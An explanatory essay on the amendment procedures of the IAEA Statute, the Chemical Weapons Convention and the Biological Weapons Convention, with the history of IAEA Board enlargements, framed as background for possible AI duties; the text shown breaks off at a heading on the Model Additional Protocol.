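# Amending the IAEA Statute, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, and what the record means for AI duties

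## What are the three treaties, and what does it mean to amend one?

The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention are three of the main treaties by which states try to keep dangerous technologies in peaceful use. Some people now propose extending the work of the bodies behind them to artificial intelligence (AI), for example by obliging states to test AI systems or report on them. Diplomats drafted all three texts before anyone was considering such duties, so a state that wants to add one needs to know whether the existing text can be read to cover it and, if not, what amending the treaty requires.

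### A constitution and two bans

The IAEA Statute is the constitution of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and came into force on 29 July 1957, once eighteen states had ratified it, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024). The Agency now has 182 members. Timor-Leste became the 182nd in September 2026, according to Jornal Económico's *Timor-Leste adere à Agência de Energia Atómica e à Convenção sobre Munições* (2026), and the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), from late November, also lists 182 states.

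Most of the IAEA Statute deals with what the Agency may do and who controls it. The Agency may promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, set safety standards and run "safeguards", the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone is turning nuclear material to military use. The Statute places few obligations on members. It does not ban nuclear weapons or require members to open their whole nuclear industry to inspectors. The Agency inspects projects that it assists, and applies safeguards elsewhere at the request of the states concerned, which consent in separate agreements. These agreements cover more states than the Agency has members. In 2024 the Agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

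Two bodies govern the Agency. The General Conference, in which every member has one vote, meets once a year to approve the budget, admit new members and vote on amendments. The Board of Governors steers the Agency between those meetings. It had 35 seats as of September 2026, when Angola won one of them, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The General Conference elects 22 of the governors for two-year terms, eleven each year, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13, mainly from the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Statute doesn't state the total of 35. Laura Rockwood, a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), reminded delegates in 2025 that one has to infer it from the Statute's provisions and from practice.

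The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and has an inspectorate to check compliance. It dates from 13 January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997, and 193 states had joined it by 2025. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The treaty text, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* of chemical weapons (1993), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Many ordinary industrial chemicals fit that definition, so the Convention lets states make and use toxic chemicals for purposes it does not prohibit. An annex sorts the chemicals that need watching into three lists, called "schedules", each with its own level of checking. A party must declare its weapons and relevant plants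 within 30 days of joining, update its industrial declarations every year, and admit inspectors to the sites.

Those inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the Convention created. The OPCW has a Conference of the States Parties, a smaller Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat with separate divisions for verification and the inspectorate.

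The Biological Weapons Convention is also a ban, but it has only a small support unit. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, came into force on 26 March 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Its central obligation, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) summarises it, is that parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Convention provides for no inspectors or routine compliance checks. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult it or ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate.

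The Convention also has no organisation to carry it out. Its Implementation Support Unit, which is part of the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office and is funded by the parties, has four staff members, up from three before 2022. The unit counted 189 parties in a United Nations background document, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, but the lower figure fits the sequence of accessions (Comoros became the 188th party in February 2025 and Kiribati followed in May), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), also counts 189 as of December 2025. The parties take their main decisions at review conferences, usually five years apart, and the tenth must meet by 2027.

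Because of these differences, amending the IAEA Statute mostly changes what an organisation may do or who runs it, whereas amending either of the weapons conventions could directly change what states must do at home. An inspection duty added to the Chemical Weapons Convention would fall to an organisation that already has inspectors, while adding the same duty to the Biological Weapons Convention would require creating an inspectorate first.

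### From proposal to binding law

An amendment is a formal change to a treaty's text under the treaty's own amendment clause. Where that clause leaves something open, lawyers turn to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which came into force in 1980. Strictly, the Vienna Convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them, which excludes the IAEA Statute and the Biological Weapons Convention. This limit matters less in practice because LegaCarta's legal guide *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the convention as a codification of customary law, and custom binds states whatever the date of their treaties.

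The process has four stages. First, a party proposes a text, which goes to every other party, and each can take part in deciding what to do about it. Second, the parties adopt the text, settling its wording by vote or consensus. Under the Vienna Convention, a conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Outside a conference, all the states that took part in drafting must agree. A treaty can set its own rule instead.

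Adopting a text does not bind any state. Each government must first put the text through the procedure its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. The state then accepts the text, normally by depositing a signed document with the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's papers. Some treaties require ratification instead, which has the same effect. In the last stage, the text enters into force, usually once a set number of states have accepted it. If the text sets no number and the negotiators have not agreed on one, it enters into force only when every negotiating state has accepted it.

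Under these default rules, a state that voted for an amendment does not have to accept it afterwards, and there is no deadline for accepting it. Even popular treaties normally take time to become binding after the text is finished. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force more than four years after it was signed.

Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention cover who is bound by an amendment. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and the ordinary rules on making treaties apply to that agreement. An amendment is therefore legally a treaty of its own, so under Article 40 it binds only those parties to the original treaty that also join it.

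Suppose an amendment to a weapons ban requires each party to admit inspectors. The amendment enters into force, and states A and B accept it but C does not. The amended treaty applies between A and B. The old text still applies between C and each of the other two, because it is the only text both sides have agreed to, so C does not have to admit inspectors. If a fourth state, D, joins later without stating a preference, it becomes a party to the amended treaty, but the old text governs its dealings with C. Both versions remain in use until C accepts the amendment.

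Article 41 covers the narrower case in which some of the parties change the treaty among themselves without offering the change to everyone. They may do this if the treaty allows it. If the treaty is silent, they may do it only if the change does not affect the other parties' rights and obligations or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole, and they must notify the others. Under these terms, a dozen parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could probably agree to inspect one another's laboratories, but they could not agree to let one another stockpile anthrax.

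These rules apply only where a treaty does not set its own, because Article 40 opens with the words "Unless the treaty otherwise provides". Under the IAEA Statute, once two thirds of the members have accepted an amendment, it comes into force for all of them, including those that voted against it. The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to the default. An amendment takes effect after a majority of the parties have accepted it, but only for those that have.

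A constitution departs from the default because an organisation cannot function with a Board of one size for the members that accepted a change and another size for the rest. Two versions of a ban can coexist, though awkwardly, since each pair of states can work out which obligations it shares. The drawback of departing from the default is a high threshold for amendment. With the present membership of 182, two thirds means 122 separate national acceptances.

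### Changing a regime without amending the treaty

Much of what states do under a treaty can change while its text stays the same.

The least formal way to change how a treaty applies is for its parties to agree on what the existing words mean. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under its third paragraph, they must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about interpretation, and any later practice that shows such agreement. For example, the first article of the Biological Weapons Convention lists developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but doesn't mention using them. According to NTI, the 1996 review conference reaffirmed that use would nonetheless violate the Convention. The parties did this without changing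 the text or seeking approval from their parliaments.

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the Vienna Convention, spent several years studying how far such interpretation can go. In 2014 its members discussed how decisions at a conference of the parties can result in a later agreement of the Article 31 kind or give rise to later practice, according to the United Nations' *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-sixth session*. In its final *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), the Commission presumed that states acting in this way mean to interpret their treaty, not to amend it, and it found no general recognition that practice alone can amend one. The line between interpretation and amendment is still blurry. Reading "use" into a ban on developing and stockpiling is plainly interpretation, since a state can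 hardly use a weapon it never had. Reading a duty to admit inspectors into a treaty that never mentions them would go beyond interpretation, and a state that objected could say it had never consented to that duty.

Decisions by a treaty's own bodies are different because the text gives those bodies the power to make them. The IAEA Statute, for instance, defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and "such other fissionable material" as the Board of Governors may determine. The Board can widen this term, on which much of the Statute depends, by an ordinary vote and without national ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical and administrative changes to its annexes. Such decisions are fast, but they cannot go beyond the power that the text grants. For example, the Board could add another fissionable material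 to the definition, but not computer chips.

The Biological Weapons Convention set up no standing body that could be given such powers, so its review conferences have worked by consensus, mostly on practical arrangements. The United Nations document describes two of these arrangements. The 1986 conference agreed on yearly exchanges of information about laboratories and disease outbreaks, and the 2006 conference created the support unit. Participation in the exchanges has been patchy. Even in the year with the most reports, 113, about 40 per cent of the parties sent nothing.

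When states want new binding obligations but do not expect all the parties to agree, they can write a protocol, a separate treaty attached to the first. It needs its own signatures, ratifications and entry-into-force rule. Like an amendment under the Article 40 default, it binds only the states that join. But a protocol leaves the parent treaty intact, and its negotiators can choose a different threshold from the one in the parent's amendment clause. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have worked on and off since 1991 towards a protocol on verification but have not yet produced one.

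The remaining option is a new treaty. The states negotiating it are not bound by the old amendment clauses and can set up whatever bodies they want, but the treaty starts with no parties, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention it creates no obligations for a state that stays out. The Chemical Weapons Convention came about in this way. Article IX of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already contained the objective of banning chemical weapons. Two decades later, states achieved this by writing a separate convention with its own inspectorate rather than amending the 1972 treaty, and they acknowledged Article IX in the new convention's preamble.

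## What must happen before an amendment to each treaty binds anyone?

Any member of the IAEA can propose an amendment to its Statute, and any party to either weapons convention can propose an amendment to that convention. An IAEA amendment needs a large majority of the members voting and later a large majority of all members, and it then binds every member. An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention also binds every party, but any one party can block it. No single party can block an amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it binds only the parties that accept it.

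### The IAEA Statute

Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute first requires the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, to send all members certified copies of a proposed amendment at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. A proposal that misses the deadline normally waits for the next yearly session. The Board of Governors or a majority of the members can request a special session, but the 90-day requirement applies there too.

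Before it votes, the Conference must consider the Board's observations on the proposal, but it is free to disregard them. The Board decides on its observations by a simple majority, and the Statute sets no deadline for submitting them. If a divided Board sent nothing, the members would have to argue about whether the Conference could vote at all, because under Article XVIII it votes "after consideration of observations submitted by the Board".

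Adoption takes two thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is a majority of the members, currently 92 of 182. If exactly 92 attended and all voted yes or no, 62 votes could adopt an amendment. If all 182 did so, it would take 122. Under the usual UN reading of "present and voting", a member that abstains is not voting, so abstentions lower the number needed further. A member that owes two years' dues has no vote, unless the Conference decides that it could not help falling behind.

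Acceptance is the harder stage because it requires two thirds of all members, currently 122 of 182. Each accepting government must complete its own constitutional procedure and deposit an instrument of acceptance with the United States, the depositary of the Statute. The total of 182 includes members that abstained, did not attend or could not vote because of their debts, so a government that never acts has the same effect as one that refuses. The Statute sets no time limit for acceptance, so an adopted amendment does not lapse and can stay open for decades.

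The number of acceptances required can also change while governments are accepting an amendment. The Statute does not fix a date for counting the members, and the natural reading is that the total is the membership at the time of counting. The IAEA listed 180 members in November 2024, making the requirement 120. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* gave 181 in December 2025, making the requirement 121, and the 182nd member raised it to 122. A state that joins the Agency without accepting a pending amendment can therefore make it slightly harder to bring into force.

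When the 122nd member accepts the amendment, it comes into force for all 182 members, including the 60 that have not accepted it. Members have completed this procedure three times, according to the foreword to the printed edition of the IAEA's *Statute*. Some amendments, including the one adopted in 1999, carry a further condition. Article XVIII also allows the Conference, by a simple majority, to order a general review of the Statute, but any resulting amendment would still have to pass both stages.

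### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Every change to the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is an amendment, except technical and administrative changes to the annexes. The first three paragraphs of Article XV govern amendments.

The proposing party sends its text to the Director-General of the OPCW, who circulates it to all the parties. An Amendment Conference must meet if at least one third of the parties, currently 65 of 193, tell the Director-General within 30 days of circulation that they support considering the proposal further. Only an Amendment Conference may consider the proposal, so it cannot proceed with fewer supporters. Supporting the conference does not commit a party to voting for the amendment. The conference normally meets directly after the next regular session of the Conference of the States Parties. The parties that requested it can ask for an earlier date, but it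 cannot meet until at least 60 days after the Director-General circulates the text.

For an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention to pass at the Amendment Conference, a majority of all parties must vote yes (97 of 193, however many attend) and none may vote no. Every party that voted yes must then ratify or accept the amendment. It enters into force for all 193 parties 30 days after the last of those parties deposits its instrument of ratification or acceptance.

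Under these rules, a single government can block an amendment in two ways. It can vote no, which defeats the amendment even if the other 192 governments support it. If it does not want to be seen blocking, it can vote yes and then never ratify. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production* calls this combination a "double veto opportunity". Yes voters have no deadline for ratifying, so the other parties may not be able to tell whether a government is deliberately blocking the amendment or its parliament is slow.

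If a government abstains or stays away from the vote, the amendment can take effect without its ratification. The amendment still binds that government once all the governments that voted yes have ratified it.

Supporters need 97 yes votes, but every yes vote beyond that adds another ratification that must arrive before the amendment can bind anyone. Suppose each government voting yes has an independent 99 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years. With 97 yes votes, the chance that all of them ratify in time is 0.99 to the power of 97, or about 38 per cent. If all 193 parties vote yes, it falls to about 14 per cent. Real ratifications are not independent, and 99 per cent is only an assumption, but extra yes votes lower the chance whatever the exact figure. A sponsor in a hurry is therefore better off with 97 reliable governments voting yes and the rest abstaining than with a unanimous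 yes vote, which would probably take longest to become law.

The records suggest that the drafters intended the vetoes. States negotiated the Convention in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, the main multilateral forum for arms control treaties. The Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) records that Anil Wadhwa of India handled the amendment clause together with other legal questions, including reservations and the settlement of disputes. The negotiating committee adopted the clause on 19 June 1992, and a week later its chairman explained the reasoning for it in the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992).

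According to the chairman, the delegations had two competing aims. They thought a security treaty should not have different provisions for different states, so an amendment had to take effect for all parties at the same time. But much of the Convention has to be carried out through national law, and some of it affects rights that national constitutions protect. Several states therefore insisted that no amendment should enter into force without ratification by their parliaments. Requiring every party to ratify would have met both aims, but the chairman wrote that it would have made the Convention "unamendable".

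The compromise was to require ratification only from the states that vote yes. According to the chairman, a parliament that wants to keep its right of ratification can make sure that its government attends the Amendment Conference and votes. The veto came from a separate bargain with states that wanted to make certain articles impossible to amend. Giving every party a veto was essential to winning them over.

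The voting rule was already in the August 1991 draft of the Convention. That November, before the text was final, the international lawyer Andrea de Guttry (1991) objected in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that the rule made the Convention virtually impossible to amend. De Guttry pointed out that other disarmament treaties usually let two thirds of those present and voting adopt an amendment, and cited the IAEA Statute and the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. The exception was the Treaty of Rarotonga, which set up a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific.

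"Virtually impossible" is a fair description of making a contested change, but an overstatement for one that no state opposes. The difficulty appealed to states that wanted some articles left alone. Negotiators did not treat the rule as a mistake afterwards, and they put almost the same clause in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The difference is that a majority of the parties, rather than one third, must support holding the conference. An analysis of that treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) identifies the same two ways to veto. According to the analysis, the rule is meant to let governments and legislatures block an amendment without making everyone wait for states that did not vote, and to avoid a "two-tiered" regime in which an amendment binds only some of the parties.

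The United States has since taken the course that the chairman described for parliaments. The Senate attached conditions to its consent to the Convention in 1997, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) reprints them. Under the sixth condition, a US representative must attend every Amendment Conference and vote yes or no on every proposal, and the President must submit any adopted amendment to the Senate. The summary of the resolution in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* lists the same requirements.

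The United States therefore cannot abstain without breaking the Senate's terms. Every amendment needs an American yes vote and then the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If every other parliament imposed a similar condition, an amendment would in effect need ratification by every party, which the drafters had rejected as unworkable.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention, any party may propose an amendment. Once a majority of the parties have accepted it, the amendment enters into force for those parties. It enters into force for each remaining party on the day that party accepts it.

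The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, so a majority is 95. When the 95th party accepts an amendment, it enters into force for the 95 that have accepted it. The other 94 remain bound by the original text, which also still governs relations between the two groups.

Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention omits most of the amendment procedure that the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out in detail. It has no notice period, no meeting, no minimum number of supporters for calling one, and no adopting vote. On paper, a government could write an amendment, circulate it and wait for 95 acceptances. But all 95 states must accept the same words, so somebody has to settle the wording first. The obvious place to do so is a review conference, where decisions need consensus. A state that objected there could hold up the text, and so could have in practice a veto that Article XI does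 not give it. The sponsors could meet elsewhere, but they would then be asking 95 governments to accept a text that the usual forum had failed to agree on.

Governments also have different incentives under the Biological Weapons Convention. One that dislikes an amendment has no need to fight it, because it can decline to accept it. If some states stay out, a training requirement or a change to the wording of a report loses little, but an inspection duty is much weaker, because the states that others most want to inspect are free to decline. Each government may also wait for its rivals to accept first, and if enough governments wait, the amendment never reaches 95 acceptances.

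### Leaving a treaty over an amendment

Since an IAEA amendment can bind a member against its will, paragraph D of Article XVIII of the Statute lets a member withdraw from the Agency whenever it is "unwilling to accept an amendment". Since July 1962, five years after the Statute took effect, the same paragraph has also let any member leave at any time, for any reason. The first amendment came into force on 31 January 1963, so no amendment has bound a member that could not have left anyway.

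A member withdraws from the Agency by sending written notice to the United States, the depositary. The Statute requires no waiting period or reason. The member still owes its contribution for that year and must honour the contracts it has made for Agency projects. Safeguards agreements are separate treaties, so leaving the Agency does not by itself end them.

US law goes further than the Statute by making American participation in the Agency depend on the Senate's consent to amendments. PolicyRisk's *Termination of Authority and Participation in Agency* reproduces the provision, section 2026 of Title 22 of the US Code, as it stood in April 2026. If members adopt an amendment under Article XVIII and the Senate formally votes to refuse consent, the legal authority for the United States to participate ends once the Senate notifies the President. The Secretary of State keeps enough authority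 to settle outstanding obligations and pay salaries and travel costs, and American representatives stay in office only as long as it takes to wind up US participation.

Only a formal refusal has this effect. If the Senate never votes, American participation is unaffected. Senators who dislike an amendment therefore have a good reason not to bring it to a vote, and a President has a reason not to press for one that might fail.

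The provision applies to an amendment "adopted in accordance with article XVIII–C", but it is unclear what "adopted" means, because that paragraph covers both the vote in the General Conference and the later acceptance by two thirds of the members. If it means the vote alone, a Senate refusal could end American participation over an amendment that never comes into force. If it means both stages, the refusal matters only once the amendment already binds the United States. On either reading, the law removes domestic authority to participate but does not itself end membership. To withdraw, the United States would have to notify the depositary, which is its own government.

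Neither weapons convention gives parties a special right to withdraw over an amendment. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, as the US *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains. It must give 90 days' notice to the other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. An unwelcome amendment does not obviously qualify, though the withdrawing state makes that judgement. A party that attends the Amendment Conference should seldom need to withdraw, because it can vote against the amendment. States that abstained or stayed away might need to if they later dislike the result.

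Parties can leave the Biological Weapons Convention on almost the same terms under Article XIII, by giving three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. But a party to that convention that dislikes an amendment does not need to leave, because it can keep the original text.

### One proposal under all three treaties

Suppose a government wants to add the same sentence to each treaty, requiring every state to hold a training course for its own officials every two years. The proposal would not affect the balance of power, and few governments would care much either way. The table shows how many states would have to approve it under each treaty, given current membership.

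| | IAEA Statute (182 members) | Chemical Weapons Convention (193 parties) | Biological Weapons Convention (189 parties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | Any member | Any party | Any party |
| Before a vote | 90 days' notice; observations from the Board | Support from 65 parties within 30 days; at least 60 days before the conference | No rules |
| Votes to adopt | Two thirds of those voting: 122 if all vote, 62 if only a quorum of 92 votes | 97 in favour and none against | No vote required |
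| Acceptances needed | 122 | Every party that voted yes, so at least 97 | 95 |
| Whom it binds | All 182 members | All 193 parties, 30 days after the last required ratification | Only the parties that accept |
| Who can block | 61 members, by not accepting; also 61 by voting no if all vote | Any party, by voting no; any yes voter, by not ratifying | No single party; 95 parties, by not accepting |
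| Exit | Written notice at any time, without reasons | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events and supreme interests | Three months' notice, on the same ground |

Suppose that exactly 100 of each treaty's member governments turn up to vote for an amendment and get it through their parliaments. The remaining governments have no opinion and do nothing.

At the IAEA, the General Conference adopts the amendment by 100 votes to none, and those 100 governments then accept it. The amendment still binds nobody, including them, until 22 of the indifferent governments also accept it.

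Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the same 100 governments can convene the Amendment Conference and adopt the text. Once all 100 have ratified, the training duty binds all 193 parties, including 93 that never voted on it or put it to their parliaments. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 100 acceptances also bring the amendment into force, but it does not bind the 89 parties that have not accepted it.

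The level of support is the same each time, but the results differ because each treaty has different rules for governments that do nothing. At the IAEA, an inactive government counts against the amendment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it does not, as long as 97 others vote yes, and it is then bound by the amendment. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, an inactive government makes the majority harder to reach, but it is not bound by the new duty if the others reach that majority.

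If one of the indifferent governments decides to vote no, the outcome changes only under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where that single vote defeats the amendment. Under the IAEA Statute, the tally becomes 100 to 1 and the amendment is still 22 acceptances short. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the objector declines to accept the amendment, as 88 other parties already do.

If one of the 100 supporters holds an election and its new parliament will not ratify, the IAEA amendment is 23 acceptances short, and the Biological Weapons Convention amendment binds the other 99 states. The Chemical Weapons Convention amendment binds nobody, because all 100 governments that voted yes must ratify it, even though 97 yes votes would have been enough to adopt it.

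More support helps at the IAEA, where the 122nd acceptance would bind all 182 members, even if the other 60 never accepted. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every party that votes yes must ratify before an amendment takes effect, so 22 extra yes votes would mean 22 extra ratifications to wait for. The sponsors could ask less committed supporters to abstain, but not the United States, because the Senate's 1997 condition obliges the US representative to vote. Since a single no vote blocks an amendment, the United States would have to vote for the training course, and the other 192 parties would then have to wait for the Senate to consent to ratification.

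## How has the IAEA changed since 1957, with and without amending its Statute?

Three amendments to the IAEA Statute have entered into force since 1957, and all three changed who sits on the Board of Governors. Over the same period, the Agency took on most of the inspection work it does today without amending the Statute for any of it.

According to the IAEA, the amendments came into force on 31 January 1963, 1 June 1973 and 28 December 1989. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board that draws on the Agency's archives, gives 20 February 1963 for the first and 1990 for the third. The IAEA circular announcing the first amendment, *Amendment of Article VI.A.3 of the Statute*, is dated 20 February but gives 31 January as the date the amendment came into force.

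### Seats for Africa and the Middle East, 1961 to 1963

The first Board had 23 members. Ten held designated seats because of their nuclear technology: the five most advanced states, and the most advanced state in each area that those five did not represent. Three more held designated seats as producers of raw nuclear material or suppliers of technical assistance. The General Conference elected the other ten. For these purposes, the Statute divided the world into eight areas and treated Africa and the Middle East as one area.

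The dispute began over three elected seats, known to diplomats as floating seats, that belonged to no area. South Africa's delegate later told the Board that the negotiators of the Statute had reached an unwritten understanding to give two of these seats to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. Not every government had agreed to it. At the first election, in 1957, Egypt won the one elected seat for its area. Morocco stood for a floating seat, but all three went to other countries: Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment that would improve African and Middle Eastern representation.

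South Africa proposed two more elected seats. Argentina feared that Latin America would lose out, and proposed two more designated seats instead, one for each region. The Soviet Union wanted a new Board, with a third of the seats each for socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but it never submitted a text. Iraq and Mexico then took over the South African proposal and rewrote it to guarantee three elected seats to Latin America and three to the region of Africa and the Middle East. Every Board member except Argentina said it would vote for this version, though Canada added that it would do so "without enthusiasm".

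The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation on 4 October 1961. At the same session it again elected no African state to the Board, which India's delegate called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to sit as observers with all the rights of a member except the vote. A few governments called this "second-class membership", but nobody voted against it.

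Governments accepted the amendment quickly. According to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.3 of the Statute* (1962), the Agency had 77 members in September 1962, so the amendment needed 52 acceptances, and it had received 38. The list in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1963) shows that Ethiopia's acceptance on 31 December was the 52nd. The amendment took effect on 31 January 1963, almost sixteen months after the vote, when Spain became the 53rd state to accept it. The extra acceptance was probably needed because new members had joined since September.

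The United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted the amendment by the end of July 1962. By the following summer, 55 states had accepted it. Argentina, which had opposed the amendment, and Mexico, which had co-sponsored it, were not among them, but it still bound both countries.

### The enlargement after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 to 1973

The second amendment followed from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. Many of those states wanted more say in the Board, which would direct the inspectors. In September 1968, a United Nations conference of non-nuclear-weapon states recommended that the Board represent a broader range of developing countries, and the General Conference then asked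 the Board to review its composition.

The Board set up a committee of all its members, which began substantive work in April 1969 and had eight rival proposals by February 1970. Pakistan argued that permanent seats, if anyone deserved them, should go only to states with nuclear weapons. Belgium wanted to allot seats partly by installed nuclear power and fuel-cycle industry. The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) proposed 31 seats, four for nuclear-weapon states and the rest divided among regions. Italy wanted to keep the existing formula and add seats of both kinds, a plan that eventually attracted 27 co-sponsors. Singapore's delegate compared Article VI, which governs the Board's composition, to a hornets' nest that members should touch as seldom as possible, and asked for a flexible formula that would last.

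The committee never agreed on a text, so the question returned to the Board, whose members then argued over procedure. Some wanted the Board to recommend one amendment to the General Conference. The Soviet Union replied that the Statute only allowed the Board to submit observations on the proposals before it. In July 1970 the Board sent five proposals to the Conference without recommending any of them, and the Director General attached a summary of the discussion. The Conference went on to vote even though the Board was divided.

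The two main proposals were a Western-backed text that followed Italy's plan and a Soviet-backed text for a smaller Board of 31. The Soviet delegation argued that a smaller Board would give developing countries proportionately more weight, and Czechoslovakia complained that the Western-backed text gave Western Europe too many permanent seats. Mayhew found that 20 of the 25 Board members supported the Western-backed text and three supported the Soviet one. At the Conference, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried and failed to cut the number of "most advanced" members in the Western-backed text from nine to seven. The Conference adopted the text by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so 42 votes would have been enough.

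The amendment abolished the separate seats for producers and suppliers, raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine, and increased the elected seats from 12 to 22. It also made Africa a separate area and grouped the Middle East with South Asia. The amendment, which created a Board of 34, took effect on 1 June 1973, about two years and eight months after the vote, and bound every member, including the nine governments that had opposed it.

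### The seat for China, 1984 to 1989

By 1984 members had been arguing for seven years about adding elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, a dispute that eventually led to the 1999 amendment. That year they also needed another designated seat for the People's Republic of China, which became entitled to one when it joined the Agency. The Board recommended raising the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten, "unanimously and even without any discussion" according to the meeting record, and the General Conference adopted the amendment the same year.

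This was the easiest of the three amendments to adopt, but it took the longest to enter into force, at more than five years. A likely reason is that nobody was waiting for it, since China had held a designated seat since 1984, bringing the Board to 35 members before the amendment took effect.

The old wording may have allowed that. It gave designated seats to the nine most advanced members and to the most advanced member in each area not represented among those nine. If China replaced a state that was the only one of the nine from its area, that state could return as the area's representative. The Board would then have 13 designated members instead of 12, without any change to the text.

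| | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | From adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Statute, 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | |
| Amendment of 1961 | 13 | 12 | 25 | Almost 16 months |
| Amendment of 1970 | 12 | 22 | 34 | About 2 years 8 months |
| Amendment of 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | About 5 years 3 months |

The three cases suggest that opposition at the vote is a poor guide to how long acceptance takes, though they are too few to establish a trend. Nine states voted against the 1970 amendment, yet it took about half as long to come into force as an amendment that the Board had not needed to discuss. The earlier enlargements gave seats to governments that did not yet have them, so those governments had a reason to press for acceptance.

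All three amendments also required little of the governments that accepted them. Agreeing to a larger Board did not oblige a government to admit inspectors, change its criminal law or regulate an industry. The amendments changed only parts of Article VI, so Article III, which lists the Agency's functions, still has its original wording. Members have never brought into force an amendment that gave the Agency a new function, and they may be less willing to accept one than their record on Board seats suggests.

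### Safeguards at the request of states

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would allocate nuclear material for peaceful use. Much of the Statute still describes such an organisation. Article IX, for example, deals with how members hand over nuclear material and how the Agency stores it and passes it on to other members.

The Agency became the world's nuclear inspector mainly through Article III.A.5 of its Statute, which lets it safeguard materials, equipment and information that members receive from it or through it. The Agency may also apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties request them, and to any of a state's "activities in the field of atomic energy" if that state requests them.

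States used the Statute's provision on multilateral arrangements when they wrote the NPT. Article III of the NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency. Each agreement sets out what the state must report and what the inspectors may do. The state's duty to accept safeguards comes from the NPT, while the Agency's power to apply them comes from its Statute. The Statute did not need amending, because it already allowed the Agency to apply safeguards under other treaties.

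This arrangement separates the duty to accept inspections from IAEA membership, so a state can accept full safeguards without joining. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

Some states have been slow to conclude their agreements. The NPT came into force in 1970, but in 2025 three of its non-nuclear-weapon parties still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, which leaves one party without an agreement in force.

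Some states have accepted safeguards that the NPT does not require of them. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have "voluntary offer" agreements with the Agency. India, which has not joined the NPT, has an older type of agreement. The legal basis for all of these agreements is that the Statute allows the Agency to apply safeguards at a state's request.

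Within five years, the NPT had therefore given the Agency's inspectors a far larger job and set off the dispute that led to a larger Board. Only enlarging the Board required amending the Statute.

### The Model Additional Protocol

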